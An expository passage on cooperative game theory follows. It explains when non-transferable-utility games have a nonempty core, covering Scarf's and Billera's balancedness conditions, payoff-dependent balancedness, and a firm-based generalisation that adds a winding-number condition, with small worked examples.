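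Covering theorems of this kind are closely related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, whereas the Bondareva–Shapley theorem needs only linear programming. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) connects the two by proving linear programming duality directly from a covering theorem. The same argument works when continuous perturbations that grow sublinearly bend the boundaries of the linear constraints. It gives a point that satisfies every constraint, and balancing weights that are positive only on constraints that hold with equality there. Scarf's theorem follows from this nonlinear version.

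### A nonempty core without balancedness

A three-player example by Billera shows that Scarf's condition is not necessary for a nonempty core. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) analyses the example in detail.

- N can attain x if x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 0.
- The pair 12 can attain x if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- Any other coalition can give each of its members at most 0.

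The core is the single point (1, 1, 0). The pair 12 cannot improve on it, because its members already receive 2 in total. But {12, 3} is a balanced collection, and 12 and 3 can each attain their payoffs in (2, 0, 0), which N cannot attain, so the game is not balanced. If the players could transfer money, N could turn (1, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 0). Without transfers, the only division of the pair's 2 that N can match is (1, 1).

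In 1970, Billera weakened Scarf's condition by allowing members of a coalition to count unequally. Each coalition S has a list of shares p_S, which add up to 1 over its members, and a collection is balanced if some weighted average of its coalitions' lists equals the grand coalition's list p_N. A game has a nonempty core if it is balanced for some choice of shares, but no choice makes the game in the example balanced.

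- If players 1 and 2 have equal shares in 12, then {12, 3} is balanced and (2, 0, 0) violates the condition.
- If player 1 has the larger share, then {12, 2, 3} is balanced, and (2, 0, 0) violates the condition again.
- If player 2 has the larger share, then {12, 1, 3} is balanced and (0, 2, 0) violates it.

Other choices of p_N do not help either. Predtetchinski and Herings therefore let the shares depend on the payoff vector. In the example, they give the larger share in 12 to the member with the lower payoff, and allow any shares when the payoffs are equal. At (2, 0, 0), player 2 has the larger share, so a balanced collection that contains 12 but not N must also contain 1 or 13 to make up player 1's share. Neither can give player 1 a payoff of 2, so the violation disappears.

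**Theorem (Predtetchinski and Herings).** The core is nonempty if and only if the game is balanced for some rule that assigns a set of possible shares to each payoff vector.

The rule must assign a convex set of shares to each vector and have a closed graph. To prove that a nonempty core implies balancedness, take a core vector x*. For any vector x and coalition S, raise or lower the members' payoffs by the same amount until they reach the limit of what S can attain, and do the same starting from x*. Choose shares for S that, used as weights, give both results the same total. If every coalition in a balanced collection can attain x, these equalities imply that N can attain x.

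This proof constructs the rule from a core vector, so it gives no way to test whether a game's core is nonempty. For ordinary games, the equal shares work whenever any shares do, and checking a finite list of inequalities determines whether the core is nonempty.

In *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007) independently developed a similar condition from the theory of prices in economies with nonconvex production. They interpret the shares as rates at which members of a coalition can transfer payoffs at a given vector. Their condition applies only to the outer frontier, the vectors that some coalition can attain but that no coalition can improve on for all its members. It guarantees that the core contains a vector at which the transfer rates of the coalitions that can attain that vector balance those of N.

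In a three-player example from Bonnisseau and Iehlé, each player can get 1 alone, a pair can give one member up to 2 if the other gets at most 1, and N can attain any payoff vector with a total of at most 3. The core is the single point (1, 1, 1), but no fixed shares make the game balanced, even if balancedness is checked only on the outer frontier. They instead choose shares that depend on the payoff vector x, so that the payoffs in x, weighted by the shares, add up to 1, as they do at (1, 1, 1). N cannot attain (1, 2, 1), and every coalition that can must give player 2 a share of 0. N gives player 2 a share of ⅓, so these coalitions do not form a balanced collection and (1, 2, 1) does not violate the balancedness condition.

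They also give a necessary and sufficient condition that uses fixed shares but changes the game. The core is nonempty exactly when we can enlarge what the smaller coalitions can attain, without changing V(N), so that the resulting game is a limit of games that satisfy Billera's condition on the outer frontier. This simplifies a characterisation that Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen published in 1987.

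### Firms instead of coalitions

Bludov and Musin's 2025 generalisation of Scarf's theorem replaces coalitions with firms. Each firm has a set of attainable payoff vectors and a resource vector, which lists how much of each resource the firm uses. A collection of firms is balanced if positive multiples of their resource vectors add up to the total resources r. In an ordinary game, the resources are the players' time, and coalition S has the resource vector e_S. The grand coalition becomes a firm that uses r, and a game is balanced if, whenever every firm in a balanced collection can attain a payoff vector, this firm can too.

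Balancedness alone no longer guarantees a nonempty core. Suppose there are two resources, r = (1, 1), and a payoff is a single number. Firm 1 uses only the first resource and can attain payoffs up to 0, while firm 2 uses only the second and can attain payoffs up to 1,000. The grand firm can attain payoffs up to 0. The game is balanced because the payoffs that firms 1 and 2 can each attain are those up to 0, and the grand firm can attain them too. But firm 2 can improve on every payoff the grand firm can attain, so the core is empty.

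The theorem therefore needs a second condition, which concerns the labels in Shapley's proof. With three resources and three payoffs, we label each point of a plane with the firms that can attain the payoff vector reached by raising all payoffs equally from that point. As we travel around a large loop in the plane, the resource vectors of these firms, rescaled to lie in a common plane, trace a path around r. The condition is that this path winds around r a nonzero number of times. Some point inside the loop then has labels that form a balanced collection, and if the game is also balanced, the core is nonempty. In ordinary games with at least two players, the restriction on boundary labels guarantees a winding number of 1 or its equivalent in other dimensions. In the example with two firms there is no loop, because payoffs are single numbers and the plane shrinks to a point.

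Bludov and Musin apply the model to games with threats, in which a coalition can block payments to players outside it. Threats can change the winding number and even make the fractional core empty, which never happens in a game with ordinary coalitions.
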